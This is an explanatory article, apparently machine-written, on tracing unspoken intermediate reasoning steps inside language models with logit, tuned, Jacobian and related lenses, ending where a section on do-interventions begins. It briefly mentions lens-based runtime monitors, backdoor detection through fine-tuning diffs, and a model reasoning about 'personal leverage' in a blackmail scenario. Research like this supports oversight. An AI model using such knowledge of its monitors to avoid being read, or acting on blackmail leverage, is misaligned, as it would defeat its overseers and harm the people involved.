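# Tracing intermediate reasoning steps inside language models and testing whether a decision depends on them

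## How a language model computes, and what counts as a step

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside an AI model produce its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Some of this research examines intermediate reasoning steps. A language model often needs a fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers try to find that fact inside the model, change it, and see whether the answer changes too. They do this partly to improve oversight, since people who supervise a model can usually read only what it writes. Much of its reasoning is never written down, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out.

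The best-known example of tracing intermediate steps comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, was given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and continued with "Austin". A person would first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. It is hard to tell whether the model does the same from its inputs and outputs alone, and finding out requires knowing how a language model computes.

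### From text to vectors and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ it is

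$$p(a,b,c)=p(a)\cdot p(b\mid a)\cdot p(c\mid a,b).$$

The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which gives a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, for that token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B-it, the small open model that *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) examines, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

Interpretability researchers mostly describe what the layers do in terms that go back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For every token the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, here $h_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. A layer has two blocks, attention and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multi-layer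 perceptron), and each makes its own addition:

$$h'_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell=h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each block.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $t$ a head computes a query vector $q_t$, and at every position $j$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. How well the query matches each key decides how much of each value the head copies over:

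$$a_{t,j}=\operatorname{softmax}_{j\le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),\qquad \text{output at } t \;=\; W_O\sum_{j\le t}a_{t,j}\,v_j.$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Softmax turns a list of scores $z$ into positive weights that sum to one, by the rule $\operatorname{softmax}(z)_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$.

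The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that makes it much longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix that returns it to length $d$. Barez and colleagues write that models often retrieve facts in these blocks, so a model could plausibly link Dallas to Texas there.

After the last layer $L$ the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary entry. This gives one score per token, the logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

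$$p(\text{next token})=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary had only three entries, with logits of 3 for Austin, 1 for Dallas and 0 for Houston. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

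Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any layer is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks at that position. Elhage and colleagues note that what a block adds stays there unless a later block actively deletes it, which makes it reasonable to look for an intermediate result in the middle of the model. But a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many internal units as the hidden state has dimensions, and dozens of these blocks add to the same state. A hidden state that represents Texas therefore also represents many other things in the same 2,560 numbers.

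Language models normally keep one vector per token, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that keep several parallel residual streams per token and mix them between layers with learned matrices. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that in the 43-layer Flash version, the mixing is strongest in layers 0 to 21 and nearly absent after that. A hidden state in such a model consists of several vectors, so researchers have to specify which of them an experiment reads or changes.

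### The grid of layers and tokens

These states form a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. The embeddings are at the bottom and the predictions at the top. Each cell is a site, a place where a researcher can read or change a hidden state. If each of the eight words in the Dallas sentence is one token, Gemma's grid has 272 sites above the embeddings, which together hold close to 700,000 numbers.

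Information in the grid can travel only up and to the right, because each layer works from the output of the layer below and attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones. A change at one site can therefore affect only sites in higher layers, in the same column or in columns further right. Only the last column has access to the whole prompt, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls it the natural place for any computation that depends on the full input. The model makes a prediction at the top of every column, but only the last column's prediction is used for the next word.

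As the vector at a token position passes through the model's layers, it goes from encoding little more than the token's identity to encoding a prediction of the next token. If the model forms intermediate results, they must appear in the layers between.

### The Dallas question

Researchers call Texas an unspoken intermediate, a concept that the answer seems to require but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the grid, the last column begins as the embedding of the word "is", which has no connection with Dallas. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could predict the next token only from the current one. So if the model outputs Austin for Dallas and Sacramento for Oakland, attention must have carried something from the city's column to the last one. The question is what it carried.

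The model could have arrived at the same output, "Austin", in several ways. The Dallas column could have passed Dallas to the last column, whose later layers then worked out Texas and then Austin. The Dallas column could have already looked up the state and passed on Texas. It could even have passed on Austin, since the words "the capital of the state containing" come before Dallas and so are available in that column. Lindsey and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model met a similar sentence in its training data and memorised the completion, in which case it may never have formed Texas anywhere.

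Testing a model on more questions of the same kind does not show whether it takes two steps or a shortcut. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses 100 such questions, half with a US state as the intermediate and half with another country. A model that answers them all correctly may be taking two steps each time, or it may have memorised a long list of cities and capitals. Asking the model how it arrived at Austin does not help much either, because it can write "Dallas is in Texas" whether or not Texas played any part in its computation. The model can also use both routes at once, since both would add to the same residual stream and raise the logit for Austin.

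### Three things called a step

The word "step" has three meanings in this literature, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others without further argument.

A step can be a result that forms between layers while the model predicts a single word. The model doesn't write this result down, but it forms at a particular layer in a particular column. The Dallas question is about a step of this kind. The number of layers limits how many such steps can follow one another, because only higher layers can use a lower layer's result.

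A step can also be a latent thought. Some experimental models run several times before they answer. Each time, they feed the hidden state from the top of the last column back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would feed in a word. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies two training methods that produce such models, in sequences of six latent thoughts. Each latent thought has gone through the full stack of layers, so a chain of them can be much deeper than one pass. Unlike a written word, which keeps only the choice of one vocabulary entry, a latent thought keeps the entire vector, but people can't read it directly.

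Third, a step can be a sentence in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. An example is "Dallas is in Texas". Anyone can read the sentence, and the model can use it, through attention, when producing each later word. Li and colleagues mention the familiar worry that such text may rationalise an answer after the fact and fail to reflect the computation behind it.

Papers do not always use these categories. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts both hidden activations and latent tokens as implicit reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) separates them, calling reasoning within the hidden states "vertical" and latent thoughts that the model produces one at a time "horizontal". Steps of one kind can also contain steps of another. To write the sentence "Dallas is in Texas", a model predicts each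 word with a pass through all its layers, and each pass has intermediate results of its own. The model may therefore have represented Texas internally, or even Austin, before it writes the step that names Texas.

### The argument from an edit

Suppose a researcher finds a site in the Dallas column where a readout, meaning any procedure that turns a hidden state into words, gives "Texas". That alone shows little about the answer, because the state may be like a scoreboard, in Anthropic's comparison, which follows a game without affecting it. To test this, the researcher performs a do-intervention, overwriting the state to replace Texas with California and letting the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes to Sacramento, the researcher still needs four premises, each of which can fail, to conclude that the model's decision, its final answer of Austin in the ordinary run, depended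 on the Texas step.

1. **The readout names what the state holds.** It may instead have picked up a pattern that merely goes along with Texas and that later layers ignore.
2. **The edit changes that content and little else.** The vector for California may have some Sacramento mixed into it, so that the edit supplies the answer together with the step.
3. **The decision changes because that content changed.** An edit can push a state to values the model never meets in normal use, and the answer may then change because the computation has broken down.
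4. **What holds for the edited run holds for the unedited one.** The ordinary run may have reached Austin by a memorised shortcut, and the edit may have given weight to a route that otherwise contributed little.

The first two premises are easy to confuse because researchers often use the same vector to detect a concept and to edit it. *MicroLens* separates the two uses, and so does *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which studies features that researchers can decode well but that do not behave as expected when edited. Nobody has an independent record of what a state in a large model contains, so *Pretty Linear Liars* starts from a tiny artificial task with three hidden conditions, where researchers can calculate exactly both the true content of the state and the correct output after any edit.

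*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's post, raises the concern that an intermediate's vector may already contain part of the answer. It uses a spider instead of Texas as its example, where the vector for "spider" might contain some "8", the number of its legs. This also bears on the third premise, because the answer would then change without the model having reasoned from the new intermediate. It is easier to recognise when the computation has simply been damaged. A damaged computation could produce almost any word, so a change to Sacramento in particular is much better evidence than a change to something other than Austin.

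The fourth premise is easy to overlook. From the first three, a researcher knows only that editing this site can change the answer, which is a fact about the edited run. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Similarly, if the researcher removes the representation of Texas and the model still outputs Austin, the model may not have been using that representation, or a second copy or another route may have made up for the loss.

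The premises matter differently for the other kinds of step. A written sentence needs no readout because the step is already in words, but it is uncertain whether the model's answer depends on those words. Researchers can also test latent thoughts without a readout. Li and colleagues set a whole latent thought to zero and check whether the answer changes. This test doesn't rely on the first premise, but it removes everything in the vector at once, so a changed answer shows at most that the answer depends on something in that thought, which need not be Texas.

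## Reading a hidden state as words

Before researchers can edit the step "Texas" they have to find it, which means turning a hidden state into words. Three readouts do most of this work: the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. All three reuse the model's own output layer, which in normal use receives only the state at the top of a column. A state from lower down still has layers ahead of it, so each lens puts a simple map $T_\ell$ in place of those layers:

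$$\operatorname{lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(T_\ell(h_\ell))\big).$$

Here $\operatorname{norm}$ is the final normalisation, written $\mathrm{LN}$ earlier. The lenses differ only in $T_\ell$, but this choice determines what the resulting list of words means.

### The logit lens

The logit lens leaves the state as it is, so $T_\ell(h)=h$ and

$$\operatorname{logit\ lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

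The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens on the forum LessWrong in 2020, after applying a GPT model's output layer to its intermediate states and getting distributions that made intuitive sense. The lens gives the prediction the model would make if every later block added nothing to the residual stream. It needs no fitting, and reading a state takes one multiplication by $W_U$.

*U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes the logit lens as approximating the remaining layers by the identity, the map that returns its input unchanged. This assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, so that the direction that represents Texas at the output layer also represents Texas at layer 10. The assumption is reasonable near the top, where only a few additions to the residual stream remain, but nothing guarantees it in lower layers. Training rewards a model for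 its final predictions, so a middle layer can represent Texas along any direction that the later layers can use.

An explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, *J-Space* (2026), gives an example from the base version of Gemma-3-4B. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and the unspoken intermediate step is "spider". In the model's middle layers, the logit lens gives words such as "been", "not" and "a", which could follow "has" in almost any sentence. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The Jacobian lens finds the animal earlier, so someone using only the logit lens might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't identify it until the last quarter of its layers.

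### The tuned lens

The logit lens hardly works on some models. Belrose, Furman and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), could not get plausible predictions from it for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. On one sample text, its output for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo made no sense before layer 21. They attribute this to representational drift, meaning that the same feature may be represented differently at different layers. According to the documentation for their software, *Tuned Lens*, representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from one layer to the next.

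Their remedy is to learn a translation for each layer. It is an affine map, meaning multiplication by a matrix followed by the addition of a constant vector:

$$T_\ell(h)=A_\ell h+b_\ell.$$

To train it, researchers run the model on ordinary text and record its final distribution $p$ over the next token. The lens produces its own distribution $q_\ell$ from the state at layer $\ell$. Training then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, and nothing in the model itself, to minimise the average of

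$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q_\ell(w)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. After training, the tuned lens predicts the model's final output as well as any affine map can from the state at that layer.

The tuned lens can obscure intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared it with other lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. In one of their prompts, the unspoken intermediate is Mars and the answer is "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. "Mars" appeared at some layers, but ranked below words that predicted the output. They describe this as a tendency to "skip ahead". It follows from the lens's training objective. If a state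 contains enough information to guess the answer, the map does best by translating that information straight into the answer, even if the model has not computed it yet.

In the lowest layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that $A_\ell$ is close to the identity and that the constant $b_\ell$ accounts for the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same distributions. Because $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, the improvement in those layers does not come from the particular state being read.

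### The Jacobian lens

The third lens is based on which words the model would become more likely to output if this state changed slightly. It uses the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. For a function that turns one list of numbers into another, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ increases and the other inputs stay fixed.

For a hidden state at position $t$ and a final state at position $t'$, the Jacobian is $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$, with $t'\ge t$ because changes never travel to the left. It depends on the prompt, because the later layers are nonlinear. On a single prompt it mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the particular use that this prompt makes of the concept. The lens therefore takes an average over positions and over many unrelated texts:

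$$J_\ell=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{texts},\;t'\ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},\qquad \operatorname{lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is one square matrix per layer. With $J_\ell$ equal to the identity, the formula turns back into the logit lens.

Fitting the lens takes the following steps.

1. **Collect text.** Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble a model's training data. Nobody has to label them.
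2. **Run the model forward.** The program stores the hidden state at every layer and position.
3. **Work backwards from one coordinate.** The program takes the first of the $d$ numbers in the final state, adds up its values over all positions, and computes how that sum responds to every earlier hidden state. It does this by backpropagation, the procedure that also computes derivatives during training. One backward pass covers all layers and positions.
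4. **Average over positions.** For each layer, the program averages these derivatives over the positions of the earlier states. This gives the first row of that layer's matrix.
5. **Repeat for the other coordinates.** After $d$ backward passes the matrix for this text is complete.
6. **Average over texts.** The mean of the matrices is $J_\ell$.

Step 3 sums the effects on later positions, as Huang and Wang (2026) also note in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, whereas the formula takes an average. For sequences of equal length, the sum over all pairs of positions is a constant multiple of the average. The final normalisation removes that constant, so the list of words is the same.

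The backward passes take most of the compute. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden backdoors, counts one forward pass and $d$ backward passes per text, where $d$ is the number of values in a state. For Gemma-3-4B, $d$ is 2,560, so 1,000 texts would require 2.56 million backward passes, although in practice programs run many of them together. Far fewer texts are enough. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a lens fitted on only ten texts already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more texts improved it modestly. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda used 25 texts in a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. His group also fitted a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from four texts, which took about an hour on eight H200 processors.

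In these recipes, the derivatives usually stop at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer specialises in calibrating next-token predictions and can add noise to the readout. The lens files in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection, leave out the first four tokens of each text, whose states tend to be unusually large.

Once the matrices are fitted, reading a state takes only one more matrix multiplication per layer than the logit lens. A monitor that looks for only a few words can skip most of that computation because it needs just one direction per word. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the method's runtime demands, found that such monitoring adds almost no overhead while a model generates text.

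However, the derivative $J_\ell$ describes only the effect of a small change in the state, but the lens multiplies it by the entire state. The lens also drops the constant part of the approximation, so anything that most states have in common affects the scores. Huang and Wang encountered this problem when they extended the lens to models that process images. The same uninformative tokens ranked near the top for many images, above the name of the object. To correct for this, they subtract the average state over a set of reference images before applying the lens.

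### A toy example

In a toy example that ignores normalisation, the vocabulary has two words and each hidden state has two numbers. The unembedding matrix has the row $(1,0)$ for Texas and $(0,1)$ for Austin. Halfway through the model, the hidden state is $h=(0.5,\,2)$, and the remaining layers only swap its two coordinates.

The logit lens multiplies $h$ by the unembedding matrix, which gives scores of 0.5 for Texas and 2 for Austin. The exponentials of these scores are about 1.65 and 7.39, so Austin gets a probability of about 82%.

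The Jacobian of an exchange is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and it is the same for every text, so averaging changes nothing. Now $Jh=(2,\,0.5)$, and the Jacobian lens reads Texas at 82%.

The Jacobian lens is right in this model, because the state will reach the output layer as $(2,\,0.5)$ and the model will output Texas. The second coordinate stands for Texas in the middle of the model but for Austin at the output layer. The logit lens interpreted a middle layer's coordinates as if they had the meanings they have at the output layer.

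The example also shows how the lens yields a direction for each word. The product $W_UJ_\ell$ has one row per vocabulary entry. In the toy model the row for Texas is $(0,1)$, and its inner product with $h$, the sum of the products of their coordinates, is the score of 2. In a real model the final normalisation rescales each coordinate by a learned factor and divides the vector by its overall size. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write this as $\operatorname{norm}(z)=\Gamma z/r(z)$, where $\Gamma$ holds the learned factors and $r(z)$ is the size. If $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for word $w$, written as a column, the score of $w$ is

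$$\frac{\langle d_\ell(w),\,h_\ell\rangle}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)},\qquad d_\ell(w)=J_\ell^{\top}\Gamma^{\top}u_w.$$

The denominator is the same for all words, so the ranking depends only on the inner products. The vectors $d_\ell(w)$ are the word directions that researchers later add to a state, remove from it or swap.

### Derivative and regression

The tuned lens would also have passed this test, because it would have learned the same exchange in training. The two lenses give different results when a state correlates with an outcome it doesn't cause.

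Suppose the remaining layers leave the Texas coordinate unchanged, while attention brings in the Austin coordinate of the final state from another column. Suppose also that in every text the other column supplies Austin at three times the strength Texas has in this state, since both derive from the word Dallas. When Texas has strength 1 in this state, the final scores are then always 1 for Texas and 3 for Austin, and the model gives Austin a probability of 88%. The tuned lens takes only this state as input, and its best prediction from Texas at strength 1 is those same scores, so it also gives Austin 88%. The Jacobian lens is based on how the final scores change when this state changes and the other column stays fixed. Only the Texas score changes, so the lens gives scores of 1 for Texas and 0 for Austin, which puts Texas at 73%.

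The tuned lens correctly predicts the output, and the Jacobian lens correctly identifies what this state contributes. The tuned lens is a type of regression, so it estimates what usually accompanies a state, including everything the model works out elsewhere or later. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative to estimate what the state itself causes, which makes it more useful for finding intermediate steps the model doesn't write out. The results of Gurnee and colleagues support this. Of the three lenses, the Jacobian lens is the worst at predicting the model's next token and the best at recovering intermediates.

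Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when the two approaches coincide. They treat the average of the present and later final states as a function $f$ of the hidden state $h$. The linear map that fits this function best, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

$$W^*=\operatorname{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\operatorname{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

No derivative appears in this formula, but integration by parts supplies the link. If $p(h)$ is the probability density of the hidden states, and $f$ does not grow too fast, then

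$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla\log p(h)^{\top}\big].$$

For a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient $\nabla\log p(h)$ is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this into the right-hand side gives $\operatorname{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is $W^*$. The average derivative therefore equals the regression slope for Gaussian states, which is an application of Stein's lemma.

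Without the Gaussian assumption, the average derivative can differ from the slope of the best-fitting line. For example, the derivative of $f(h)=h^3$ is $3h^2$. If $h$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the slope are both 3. If $h$ takes only the values $-1$ and $1$, the average derivative is still 3, but $h^3$ equals $h$, so the best-fitting line has slope 1.

The Jacobian lens is a linear approximation, and it has errors because the later layers are nonlinear and hidden states are not Gaussian. Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error in Qwen3-8B, an open model, and found that they shrink in layers closer to the output. They attribute the lens's failure in early layers to the larger errors there.

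Even for Gaussian states, the theorem doesn't make the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens interchangeable, because it assumes the later states are a function of one hidden state alone. In a transformer, the later states also depend on the other columns, which the Jacobian holds fixed but a regression on one state does not. The example with the second column would give the same result if its numbers were Gaussian.

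### Effects on later words

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for the change of coordinates between layers and counts effects on words that the model may output later. Gurnee and colleagues also tried versions that count only the effect on the current column. In earlier layers, the readouts from these versions still looked better than the logit lens's, but they were only slightly better at recovering intermediates, so most of the measured gain comes from counting effects on later words.

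In the Dallas sentence, for example, the next word to predict in the Dallas column is "is", and "Texas" would be an odd continuation. But information about Texas in that column can still make the word "Texas" more likely further on, if the text later mentions the state. An average over many texts and later positions captures this effect, which a lens based only on the next word mostly misses.

The comparison between the lenses fits this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts with known intermediates and checked whether each intermediate appeared among a lens's top words at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens only slightly on two-step factual questions, but by a wide margin on rhymes, misspelled words, arithmetic and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens found almost none of the intermediates for rhymes and for passages that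 evoke a concept without naming it. For those two sets, the researchers read the state at a line break or a full stop, where the next token has little to do with the concept.

Yan and colleagues counted the sites in each prompt's grid where a known intermediate was among the top ten words. For Qwen3-8B, their ordinary lens found it at 18.7 sites on average, a lens fitted only on same-column effects at 17.1, and one fitted only on later columns at 15.0. The two kinds of effect seem to point to much the same words, at least in this model. The experiment did not include a logit lens, so it cannot show how much of the gain over that lens would remain without the later columns.

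They also measured how much each pair of positions matters, using the squared size of its Jacobian, which they call its energy. A small share of the pairs has most of the energy. Some of these connect a position with itself or its close neighbours, and matter for the next word or two. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The remaining pairs mostly add noise. Fitting the lens on only the top 20% of pairs raised the count from 18.7 to 22.1 sites, but fitting it on only the top 1% lowered the count to 16.5. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes, also keeps one matrix per layer and filters the Jacobians that go into it.

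Averaging can also hide important directions. If a direction raises a word's score in one context and lowers it in another, the two effects cancel and the word disappears from the readout, however much the direction matters in each case. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) derive a general version of this result in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show that the lens favours "coherent" features, which are directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer and has consistent effects across positions and contexts. They confirmed this on a toy transformer and a Bayes filter (an exact procedure for updating probabilities), both predicting the output of a simple random process. When they changed the task to make a feature more or less coherent, the readout changed accordingly. A concept that the model uses only in special circumstances may therefore never appear in the lens.

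### Breaking a state into word directions

A ranked list of words is a poor guide to what a state contains, because related words have similar directions. Suppose the direction for "spider" is $(1,0)$, for "spiders" $(0.8,-0.6)$ and for "legs" $(0,1)$, and the state is $(3,1)$. The inner products are 3, 1.8 and 1, so "spiders" ranks above "legs", even though the state is exactly three times the "spider" direction plus the "legs" direction.

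Sparse decomposition looks for the second kind of description. It approximates the state as a sum of a few word directions, none of them with a negative weight:

$$h_\ell\approx\sum_w a_w\,d_\ell(w),\qquad a_w\ge 0,\quad\text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_w \text{ above zero}.$$

Without the limit $k$, the question would have no definite answer. A model's vocabulary has many more entries than its hidden states have numbers, so different sets of words can add up to the same state. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 words, and build up an approximate solution for the weights with an algorithm called gradient pursuit.

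They call the set of all vectors that such sums can produce the J-space. Each choice of $k$ words defines a cone, which contains all the sums of those words with non-negative weights, and the J-space is the union of these cones. It is not a vector space, because adding two sums of 25 words each can give a sum of 50 words. A hidden state's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the part of the state that the lens cannot express in words.

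A list of words covers only a small part of what a hidden state encodes. To estimate how many words a state holds, the researchers kept adding word directions until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, this typically happened at around 25 words. Together, these words explained at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what the random directions explained. These components can still be important despite their small share of the variance, since removing them can badly damage multi-step reasoning.

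An inventory of 25 words can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After Claude had read a list containing only the word "shark", the lens gave "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The inventory also has no grammar, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't record that eight is the number of legs.

### Where in the model the words make sense

Only some layers yield sensible words. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by their percentage depth in the model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readouts are meaningful from about layer 38 to about layer 92. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones turn into the word the model is about to output.

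Several measurements support these boundaries. At a depth of around 38, the scores change from looking random to peaking sharply on a few words. From there on, the top word tends to persist from one position to the next, as we would expect of a topic or an intermediate result. The word directions also spread out at this depth, whereas in earlier layers they occupy only a small part of the available dimensions. Near 92, the lens's agreement with the model's actual next token rises sharply.

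All of these measurements use the lens, so the lower boundary might be a property of the lens rather than the model. To test this without the lens, the researchers replaced the input vector of a country's name with mixtures of two countries' vectors in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something does change in the model at that depth, but a better lens might still be able to read something in the layers below.

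The R-lens is an attempt to build one. Blank and colleagues, who introduced it in *R-Lens* (2026), suspected that errors accumulate as the derivatives pass back through many layers. They fit the lens in the usual way but change three rules of the backward pass:

- It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant.
- It does the same with the nonlinear factor in the feed-forward blocks.
- Where the model multiplies two signals, it splits the credit evenly between them.

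The model's forward computation stays the same, and the additional computation is negligible. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gives "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens doesn't give it until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000.

Blank and colleagues conclude that early layers do contain content that a lens can decode into words. Their examples support this, though "Japan" at layer 2 may only be something the model associates with sushi and not yet a step towards Tokyo. But the improvement means that an R-lens matrix no longer holds true derivatives, so its causal interpretation doesn't follow from the definition and needs support from experiments. In their experiments, removing R-lens directions lowered accuracy more than removing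 Jacobian-lens directions on nearly all the models they tried.

The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, and model size matters for the Jacobian lens too. In *J-Lens*, a post about a replication attempt on GPT-2 (a small model from 2019), the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly helped. The band of meaningful layers may also be in a different place in other models. Researchers who need a single layer sometimes pick one well inside the band. *U-Space*, for example, always reads at two-thirds of the depth, such as layer 40 of 60.

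### Concepts longer than one token

The lenses described so far can only show single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Texas" is one token, but a concept such as "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate tokens, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Even a common word may be split. Huang and Wang note that in the vocabulary of Qwen3-VL, a model for images and text, "bicycle" is one token with a space in front, but splits into "b" and "icycle" without the space. Adding up the directions of the parts doesn't help, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

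Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. One, the template lens, starts from a fixed list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it without using it. The researchers average the model's hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtract the average state over all words, and multiply by the inverse covariance matrix of the states, with a small correction for stability. By Stein's lemma, the result should resemble a Jacobian-lens direction if the states are roughly Gaussian. In a scenario involving blackmail, the Jacobian lens gave the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens gave "blackmail".

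But the method needs a few hundred forward passes per word, and it learns from what correlates with a word rather than what causes it. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as one would expect from the comparison of derivative and regression.

The second extension, the oracle lens, doesn't need a list. It trains one model to propose phrases for a hidden state and another to turn those phrases into directions, so that a sum of the directions reconstructs the state. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight. In the blackmail scenario, one of the phrases was "personal leverage over him". Because two additional models must be trained, the oracle lens takes far more compute than the other lenses.

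In Patchscopes, a method from 2024, researchers insert the hidden state into a second prompt that asks a language model to describe it, and the model answers in ordinary text. This needs little preparation and can produce phrases of any length. But a fluent description may come from the describing model's habits rather than from the hidden state. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override what the inserted state contains.

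Their own method, Concept Lens, keeps the flexibility but checks each description against the state. First it takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them into candidate concepts using the original prompt as context. Then it gives the model a fixed text that names one candidate and continues with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." Since that sentence is always the same, any difference in its hidden states must come from the candidate. The method turns this difference into a direction and measures how well it matches the state under study. In one example, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the answer is "event horizon". The Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

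Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 such prompts with five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when the first-stage tokens came from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when they came from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the lens. The states therefore usually match the right concept when it is among the candidates, and most failures occur because the first stage leaves it out.

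## Changing a hidden state and letting the model run on

A do-intervention overwrites a hidden state and lets the remaining layers run. The method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

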